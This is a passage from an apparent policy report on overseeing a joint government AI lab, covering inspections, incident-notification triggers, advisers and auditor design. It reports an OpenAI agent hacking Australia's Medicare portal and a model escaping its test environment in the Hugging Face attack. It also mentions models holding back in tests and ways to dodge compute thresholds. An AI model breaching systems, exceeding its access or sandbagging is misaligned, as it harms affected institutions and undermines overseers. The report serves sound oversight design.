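Suppose a new method raises the success rate of an inspection to 60%. A second inspection would raise the chance of learning the truth to 84%, but that gain is worth only €240,000 to the second government, less than the inspection costs, so it leaves the work to the first. The chance of learning the truth therefore falls from 75% to 60%. Even after saving the cost of one inspection, the two governments are together €55,000 worse off.

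In Gailmard's model, overseers may also gain something for themselves, such as press coverage for exposing waste. These rewards can make up for some of the missing effort, but they would probably lead governments to look for failures that make good headlines. A simpler remedy is to pay for inspections from the lab's common budget and fix a minimum number in the founding rules, so that no government has to volunteer.

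Da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht remark in *Controlling International Organisations* that few studies systematically compare the ways governments control such bodies. Their study covers the EU, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization. It examines reporting and monitoring requirements, which can work as routine inspections or as alarms, alongside checks by courts and parliaments. It does not identify a mix of controls that a lab could simply adopt.

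### Dividing the effort

Suppose the example lab's staff make 200 consequential technical decisions a year, and four of them break the council's rules. Outsiders could notice the effects of only half the decisions, including two of the breaches. Assume that outsiders report half of the breaches they could notice and that the council follows up every report. Assume also, generously, that the council's inspectors recognise any breach they examine.

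| Method | Visible breaches found per year (of 2) | Hidden breaches found per year (of 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect 20 decisions at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rely on outside alarms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Use alarms, and inspect 20 hidden decisions | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

On its own, random inspection of 10% of decisions would miss all four breaches in about two years out of three. Alarms find more than twice as many breaches as random inspection, but they never find hidden ones, which occur where nobody outside is looking. Moving all 20 inspections to hidden decisions doubles the number of hidden breaches found, although it raises the total only slightly.

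If good protection led employees to report just one hidden breach in four, the council would hear of 0.5 a year, more than it would find through the 20 inspections. A safe channel for staff is therefore probably the cheapest improvement available. But it can fail without anyone noticing, because staff may stay silent when nothing is wrong or when they are afraid, and inspections help the council tell which is the case.

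Routine inspections also affect how staff behave. If skipping a test saves a team two weeks and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must be worth more than 20 weeks to deter the team. If inspections raise that chance to 20%, a penalty worth just over ten weeks is enough. With no inspections and no whistleblowers, no penalty would deter a hidden breach.

On these figures, even complaints from a rather unreliable sentinel can be worth following up. A decision picked at random has a 2% chance of being a breach. If following up a complaint takes as much work as an inspection, and the possible harm is similar, complaints are the better use of time as long as more than one in 50 is right.

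A council could therefore rely on alarms for visible decisions and reserve its inspections for decisions where the register lists nobody outside the lab who could notice an error. In the example lab, inspectors would examine all four internal deployments each year, because a mistake there could do the most damage before anyone outside knew. They would pick the other 16 decisions at random from the remaining hidden ones, so that staff could not predict the selection. If the council receives more complaints than it can handle, it should postpone the less serious ones before it cuts inspections, since people who have complained can complain again.

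## Writing the rules on when the lab must notify governments

Inspections and complaints both depend on somebody outside management finding a problem. A council can also oblige the lab to come forward by itself. To do this, the founding rules list notification triggers, which are defined events or thresholds that oblige the lab to inform governments within a set time. The drafters have to settle seven things for each trigger:

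- the event itself
- who decides that it has occurred
- the deadline
- who receives the notice
- what the notice contains
- what work must stop in the meantime
- the penalty for silence

### Who knew what about the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in California), an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

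| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
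| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | News outlets report the prime minister's announcement | 97 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier that month and says they did not discuss the breach.

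The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as believing that no personal information had been accessed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

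The three delays had different causes, so they need different rules. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and it noticed only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. A deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten this kind of delay, so the lab also needs a deadline for staff to check the logs of agents that can reach the internet.

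OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to Australia. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August. The last nine days of the delay were inside the Australian government, and only a recipient who is on duty and knows whom to call can shorten it.

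### What the AI laws require

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice an authority such as the police |
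| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. For EFAI, that would be about 7 million GPU hours, or 7% of its planned yearly allowance.

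Developers book computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training starts that a model will reach the notification threshold. The EU's legislators gave this as a reason for requiring early notice, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

The Act also has a sensible rule for who decides. Under the text in force since July, set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify but may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, and the Commission rules on that argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer who disagrees with a designation can ask for a review after six months.

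The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, because signatories must update it regularly. They must keep their reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

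California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025), but an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as running from the incident itself. In the Medicare case, those two readings would have produced deadlines 54 days apart, so drafters should specify which one they mean.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Its reporting triggers include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*). Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the state said that it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California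 after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for similar incidents in future. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) doubts that the EU's rules cover the model OpenAI blames.

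New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version also started the 72-hour notification period when the developer learned facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A joint lab should copy that wording, because otherwise staff can delay the deadline by putting off deciding whether an incident has occurred.

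A notice under any of these rules does not by itself pause the lab's work. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because the reports go to authorities in California, New York or the EU. They also may not fully cover a joint lab. The AI Act, for example, exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The founding governments therefore need their own rules.

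### Older rules for reactors and epidemics

American nuclear plants have worked under much shorter deadlines for decades. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.72, a plant's operator must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of declaring an emergency. It must call within four hours of starting a shutdown that the plant's licence requires, and within eight hours of finding that one of the main safety barriers has seriously degraded.

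An operator can observe most of these triggers without first working out what they mean. If a running reactor shuts itself down in an emergency, the operator has to report it within four hours, even if the cause later turns out to be a faulty sensor. Operators can retract a notice that proves unnecessary.

An AI lab could use the same approach. Under a rule to report any unexpected traffic from a test environment, OpenAI's engineers would have had to report the traffic they saw in May, whether or not they understood it. That notice could have come about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

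Governments wrote the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after a Swedish plant detected the fallout. A state must notify every country that a radioactive release may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further details. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and it leaves the state that had the accident to judge whether the release could matter to others. Unlike the AI laws, however, it bases the choice of recipients on who might be harmed.

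No list of triggers can cover everything. The International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), deal with this through four questions in their Annex 2:

- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

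If a government answers yes to any two of the questions, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, without going through the questions. The WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, so it can learn of outbreaks that the government hasn't reported.

### Choosing what triggers a notice

Computing power is the easiest trigger to check, because staff can count it from the logs and know roughly how much a run will use before it starts. But it is a poor measure of what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, but SB 53 covers only models above 10²⁶ operations.

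The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. A trigger at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the company's 2026 models, though perhaps not the most capable ones.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would match the EU's threshold, but it may soon be too high. Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The council should therefore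 review the threshold at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews of its own definitions by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is a closer measure of capability than computing power, but it does not reflect post-training.

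Test results come closest to what governments want to know, but they are available only once there is a model to test, and they are only as reliable as the test. The rules also have to specify which tests the staff must run.

Incidents are the most convincing evidence, but a rule triggered by an incident notifies governments only after something has gone wrong. A rule triggered by a planned decision, such as using a new model inside the lab, gives the council time to prepare and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. SB 53 partly does this for internal use. The text published on Counsel Stack provides for large developers to submit confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

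Of the possible triggers for notification, the AI laws use changes in safeguards least. California requires large developers to publish significant changes to their written safety frameworks, but an engineer can switch off a monitoring system for a weekend without changing the framework. That may put the lab in more danger than any rewording of its policy would. A joint lab can have the monitoring system send a notice automatically whenever someone turns it off.

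### How many notices would be false alarms

Suppose the example lab tests 50 versions of its models in a year, counting intermediate ones, and two of them are dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous versions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two dangerous versions and 4.8 of the 48 harmless ones, so the council receives 6.6 notices a year, about 27% of which concern dangerous versions.

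| Test | Notices per year | Share that are real | Dangerous versions missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.6 | 27% | 0.2 |
| Catches 99% of dangerous versions | 6.8 | 29% | 0.02 |
| Wrongly flags only 2% of harmless versions | 2.8 | 65% | 0.2 |
| As above, with a second test of equal quality before any notice | 2.1 | 77% | 0.38 |

Catching more of the dangerous versions hardly changes the share of notices that are real, because most flags come from the 48 harmless ones. A second test raises that share a lot but nearly doubles the number of dangerous versions the lab misses. The figures in the last row hold only if the two tests make their errors independently. If the same team uses similar questions both times, the second test may repeat the first one's mistakes.

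The notices are worth reading even though nearly three in four are false. A flagged version is almost seven times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, and there are only 6.6 notices a year to read. Delegates may still stop reading them when they learn how many are false.

Pausing work disrupts the lab more than notifying the council does. If every flag paused a version for two weeks, the lab would lose almost ten weeks of work a year on harmless versions. If only flags confirmed by a second test did, it would lose about one week. The lab could therefore notify the council after the first flag and pause only after the second. The council would then also know about versions that the second test had cleared, one of which would be dangerous about once every five or six years.

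### A trigger table for the example lab

The numbers below are a starting point for negotiation. The shortest deadlines follow the nuclear rules, and the 24- and 72-hour ones follow the AI laws and the health regulations.

| Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | Deadline | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a run that brings a model above 10²⁵ operations | Computing manager, from the job schedule | 30 days before the start | The run, if the council calls for a vote |
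| Plan to use a new model inside the lab | Head of the team that wants to use it | 14 days before first use | That use, until the vote |
| A model's score crosses a line that the council set beforehand | Evaluation team | 72 hours | Nothing, but a second test must follow within ten days |
| The second test confirms the result | Evaluation team | 24 hours | All use of that version except further testing |
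| A model acts outside its test environment or enters someone else's system | Engineer on duty | 4 hours | That test and any others with the same set-up |
| Imminent danger to life | Anyone on duty | 1 hour | All use of the model |
| Somebody switches off or weakens a safeguard | Automatic message, with the security manager as backup | 8 hours | Work that relies on the safeguard |
| Any other event that gets two yeses to the four questions below | Any team leader | 24 hours | Whatever the council's chair orders |

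For the last row, the lab could adapt the WHO's questions and ask whether the consequences could be serious, whether the event was unexpected, whether it could affect people or systems outside the lab, and whether another government or lab might need to act. Even somebody who thought the Medicare breach was harmless would have answered yes to at least the second and third questions.

The people in the second column should be able to send a notice without the director's approval. If they stay silent, their colleagues can still use the protected whistleblower channel. Deadlines should run from when a staff member has facts that make the event reasonably likely. Staff should review the logs of any agent with internet access within seven days. Under these two rules, Australia would have heard of the Medicare breach in the last week of June.

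The lab should send each notice to a single contact point for the council and to a duty officer in each of the nine governments. The contact point has to be staffed day and night, since a four-hour deadline achieves little if the recipient checks the inbox once a day. The lab should at the same time notify any country that the incident may affect, whether or not it is a member.

A first notice can fit on one page. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The council should also ask what the staff don't yet know and when they will send the next update.

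Penalties are harder to design for a joint lab than for a company. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*. But if nine governments fine a lab they fund, they are mostly fining themselves. They could instead withhold permission for the next training run until an inspector has explained why the lab failed to notify them, and allow the manager responsible to be dismissed if the concealment was deliberate.

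The rules should penalize the lab for failing to notify governments, never for the event it reports. The European Commission takes this approach in its guidance on serious incidents, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Over-reporting and splitting work

Heavy penalties for failing to report encourage staff to report even events that probably don't qualify. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that an event is reportable, and the penalty for not reporting a reportable event is €1 million. The expected penalty is €10,000, while a notice takes an hour to write, so the manager sends one. If 200 people reason this way, the delegates may miss an important notice among the rest.

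A fee for unnecessary notices would reduce their number but also discourage the doubtful reports that the council most needs. It is probably better to make notices easy to handle. The contact point can immediately pass on anything with a deadline of eight hours or less and collect the rest in a weekly list. Staff can retract a notice with a one-line explanation, as nuclear operators do. Once a year, the council can count how many notices under each trigger were real and adjust the triggers that produced mostly false alarms. It should be slower to loosen triggers for rare and very serious events, where even one real notice in a hundred may be worth having.

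People may also be tempted to stay just below a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a team could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴, close the project, and continue training the same model with another 6 × 10²⁴ under a new name. Neither run reaches the threshold, but the finished model has been trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The remedy is to count computation for each model instead of each training run. California's law includes later fine-tuning in the total, and the EU's legislators also meant to count the computation used to generate artificial training data. The lab's rules should include both, along with any work on the model that a university or contractor does on its own computers.

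A very strict count would send the council more notices than it could handle. Staff often train small models on the output of a large one, and if the large model's whole training counted towards each of them, every small model would cross the threshold. One notice for the whole family, with capability tests for each new model, would be enough.

The council can also ask for a quarterly account of all the lab's computing. If the processors could have supplied 25 million processor-hours and the listed jobs add up to 18 million, the lab has to explain the other 7 million, which at the rate for EFAI's processors is enough for one run at the threshold. Inspectors could randomly select some of the runs they check from those between half the threshold and the threshold, where a team trying to avoid notifying governments would most likely keep its runs.

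Staff can split incidents as well. Ten small escapes from test environments may each look minor to the engineer on duty. The rules should treat incidents with the same suspected cause as one event and add up their effects. This requires someone to recognise the shared cause, which the council's delegates are unlikely to do from ten one-page notices.

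## Hiring technical advisers and outside auditors

A council that receives ten one-page incident notices needs an adviser who can see that they describe the same fault and an auditor who can check that they are accurate. Advisers help delegates understand a paper and think of questions, while auditors test whether the lab's claims are true.

The same people should not serve as both advisers and auditors. Advisers need the staff to talk to them freely, and staff are less likely to do that with someone who may have to report their mistakes. People who helped to design a test are also poor judges of it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen advised Enron while auditing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts Enron's payments at $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm stood to lose about twice as much by upsetting its client as it would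 have if it had only done the audit.

### One trusted scientist

During the Second World War, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser was his close friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist. Lindemann ran a small statistical office for him and could summarise a technical dispute in one page that a busy prime minister would read.

Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, sometimes gave him just the help he needed. In 1941 Lindemann had a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare bomber crews' reports with photographs from their aircraft. Only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

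In March 1942 Lindemann advised Churchill that bombing could make about a third of Germany's population homeless. The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow recounts in *Science and Government* (1961) that two other scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought this estimate five or six times too high but lost the argument. The air force had already decided to bomb whole towns, so Lindemann's advice may have mattered less than Snow believed. Still, Churchill could not judge whose sums were right. Lindemann also doubted that Germany was building a large long-range rocket, but V-2 rockets began hitting London in September 1944.

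A council that relies on one scientist depends on that person instead of the lab's 1,500 staff, and that person's mistakes can affect every vote. The risk is greatest if the scientist also influences which other experts the delegates hear from. A single adviser could still answer the chair's quick questions, as long as other scientists can reach the delegates directly.

### Experts in nine capitals

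Each government could instead rely on its own specialists, so an error would go unnoticed only if several independent groups missed it. But the members would start with very different levels of expertise and funding. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also list the ten members of an international network of government AI testing bodies. Six of the nine countries in the Forethought plan belong to it, but among EFAI's founders only France and the European Commission do.

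A delegate with no institute at home will probably ask a delegate who has one for advice. In the example lab, where approval takes six votes, a government can pass any proposal if five others follow its analysis, and block any proposal if three do.

Even a strong institute can lose its access for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before release. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,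 2026). The US administration reportedly dropped the request about two weeks later (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

A government that hosts a joint lab could treat its partners' experts the same way. The founding rules should therefore give every member's experts access to the same version of a model on the same day, under the same security conditions.

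### A shared technical staff

The council could also employ a technical secretariat, which would most help the members without an institute. The US Congress created a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. Its studies drew on panels of outside experts and usually set out options without recommending one, so both parties could use them.

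Large studies often took well over a year, which was too slow for some votes. The office also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it to save money. Some Republicans had also disliked its findings, especially a 1984 paper that doubted whether space-based missile defence could ever fully protect the country. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office could not operate without a budget.

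The example lab's council could employ twelve specialists on a five-year budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut. If two specialists read the paper for each of the council's twelve votes a year, each specialist would prepare two votes in depth and have the rest of the year to follow the research and answer delegates' questions. Their notes would have to be ready within a week or two, and any answer they gave one delegate should go to all nine. They would advise the council before votes, while a permanent evaluation office would judge the lab's past work.

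Governments with their own institutes should keep using them, since a secretariat of twelve people will miss things. But the secretariat gives members without institutes a second opinion that doesn't come from a partner.

### How Intelsat's members became less dependent on Comsat

The members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill bases his plan, depended heavily on Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had set up in 1962. Comsat managed the satellite system for Intelsat's first 15 years and also represented the United States on the governing committee. It therefore prepared many of the proposals on which it cast the largest vote.

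Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the other members limited this dependence. The 1964 agreement gave them free access to all inventions and technical data. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

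The 1964 agreement was also provisional, and it obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent one. Those talks began in 1969. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979.

A 15-year wait to take over management would be far too long for an AI lab. The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that in AI the lead could grow instead, leaving the other members with less bargaining power later. So if a company runs the lab, the members should agree, before they commit any money, on a date for taking over management. They should also own the technical records from the start and employ people who can read them.

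### Members who watch one another

Governments also want to know what their partners are doing inside a shared organisation. Kleine (2018) argues in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* that research on international bodies has concentrated on staff who escape the members' control and neglected members who gain private influence over the staff. A government that cannot see how much influence its partners have will suspect that they have a great deal and try to gain as much itself.

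Her main example is the European Commission. In 1967 the German agriculture ministry complained that France, Italy and the Netherlands kept close ties to their own citizens at the Commission, and it recommended that Germany do the same. The commissioners' personal offices grew from an average of 14 people in the 1970s to 25 in the late 1980s, partly in response to the influence of the team around the Commission's French president.

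Governments responded by using the Commission's structure to watch one another. By custom, a department's top official came from a different country than its commissioner. Later reforms required at least three nationalities in each commissioner's office. Members also used routine coordination meetings to find out whether a draft favoured one country. Smaller states relied on these meetings because placing their own people throughout the organisation was too expensive. Kleine concludes that they still struggled to keep up.

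She offers the theory as plausible but unproven, and most of her evidence comes from one unusually large bureaucracy. Still, a joint lab could easily adopt the idea. The two specialists who read a paper for the council should come from different countries, and neither should share a nationality with the manager who submitted it. Auditors' reports should go to all members at the same time. A government that suspects its partners of getting better information would then have less reason to set up private channels into the lab.

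### What auditors can establish with different kinds of access

Even the best secretariat relies on information from the lab. Suppose the example lab reports that its new model correctly answered 30% of the questions about laboratory procedures. An auditor's ability to assess that figure depends on what the lab lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
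|---|---|---|
| Sending questions to the model and reading its answers | Whether the model scores 30% under the lab's conditions | Whether better tools or more attempts would raise the score |
| Seeing the model's internals, retraining it and removing its safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed, and possibly whether it was holding back in the test | Whether the lab has other, riskier models |
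| Seeing training records, computing logs and past incidents, and interviewing staff | Whether earlier versions scored higher, whether staff left out bad results and whether they followed their own rules | Anything the records omit and staff conceal |

Each kind of access lets an auditor check things that the others do not. An auditor with the full weights but no records could miss the earlier version of the model that gave advice on pathogens, while one with only the records would have to trust the lab's measurements.

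A low score can come from a weak test, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions of the model without safeguards, which give a better idea of the worst case.

### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Most outside testers have worked on terms set by the labs. The British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research ran trials with deeper access than usual. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of only a few kinds of special access in all this work:

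- some internal documents and private assurances from the companies
- the models' written reasoning
- versions that do not refuse harmful requests
- one staff interview

Testers rarely had more than a few weeks before a launch, and sometimes only days. Some labs changed the model during the test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also assessed risks from future models, using private statements about OpenAI's plans. These reviews went further than ordinary model tests, but METR could do them only because the companies agreed.

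The US government's testing became less transparent in 2026. In August, the government finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. An official gave no details of how the government would score or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The order behind the tests asks companies to share powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, the White House had still not published the testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

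CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says CAISSI officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A council that relied on one member's institute would be exposed to changes like these.

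The council of a joint lab has an advantage over these testers because it can write full access into the founding rules. But the governments have paid for the lab and may want it to succeed, so they too might prefer a lenient auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's statement that "we found no problem" can mean very different things, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

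| Level | Time and cost | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safety work | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
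| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea.

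Auditing the example lab's four new models a year at AAL-2 would cost at least $4 million. That is roughly 2% of the €160 million a year that EFAI's private partners have promised, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Time is a bigger problem, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and the trigger table in the previous section gives the council only 14 days' notice before staff use a new model inside the lab. Auditors would therefore need to work at the lab all year. They could check records and procedures during the training run and leave only the final tests for the end.

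Auditors can also be right about the model they examined and still mislead the council. The public model may have strong safeguards while researchers use a more capable one internally with few restrictions. Staff may also give a model new tools a week after its audit. Each report should list the model versions and settings it covers and expire when those change significantly. Auditors can check automatically whether the model in use is still the one they tested.

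### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

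Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was usually too little to cover proper measurements.
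- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

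The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe its auditor if the only change were a higher fee, and re-checks alone would not stop it from choosing a lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI auditors may care more about their scientific reputation than Gujarat's auditors did, but if the lab decides whether to rehire them, they have a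 similar reason to please it.

### Rules for selecting, paying and re-checking auditors

A joint lab could adapt the Gujarat system as follows:

- The council's secretariat keeps a list of qualified auditors and draws one at random for each audit. Neither the lab's management nor any single government can reject the choice without proving a conflict of interest.
- The council pays a fixed fee from a budget that management does not control. The fee covers the full cost of the work and does not depend on the findings.
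- Auditors do no consulting for the lab, and they disclose any shares or other interests in AI companies.
- A second team repeats a random 20% of the tests, and the first team does not know in advance which ones.
- The lab may correct factual errors in a draft report but may not change its conclusions. If it withholds information without a good reason, the auditors assume the worst and say so.

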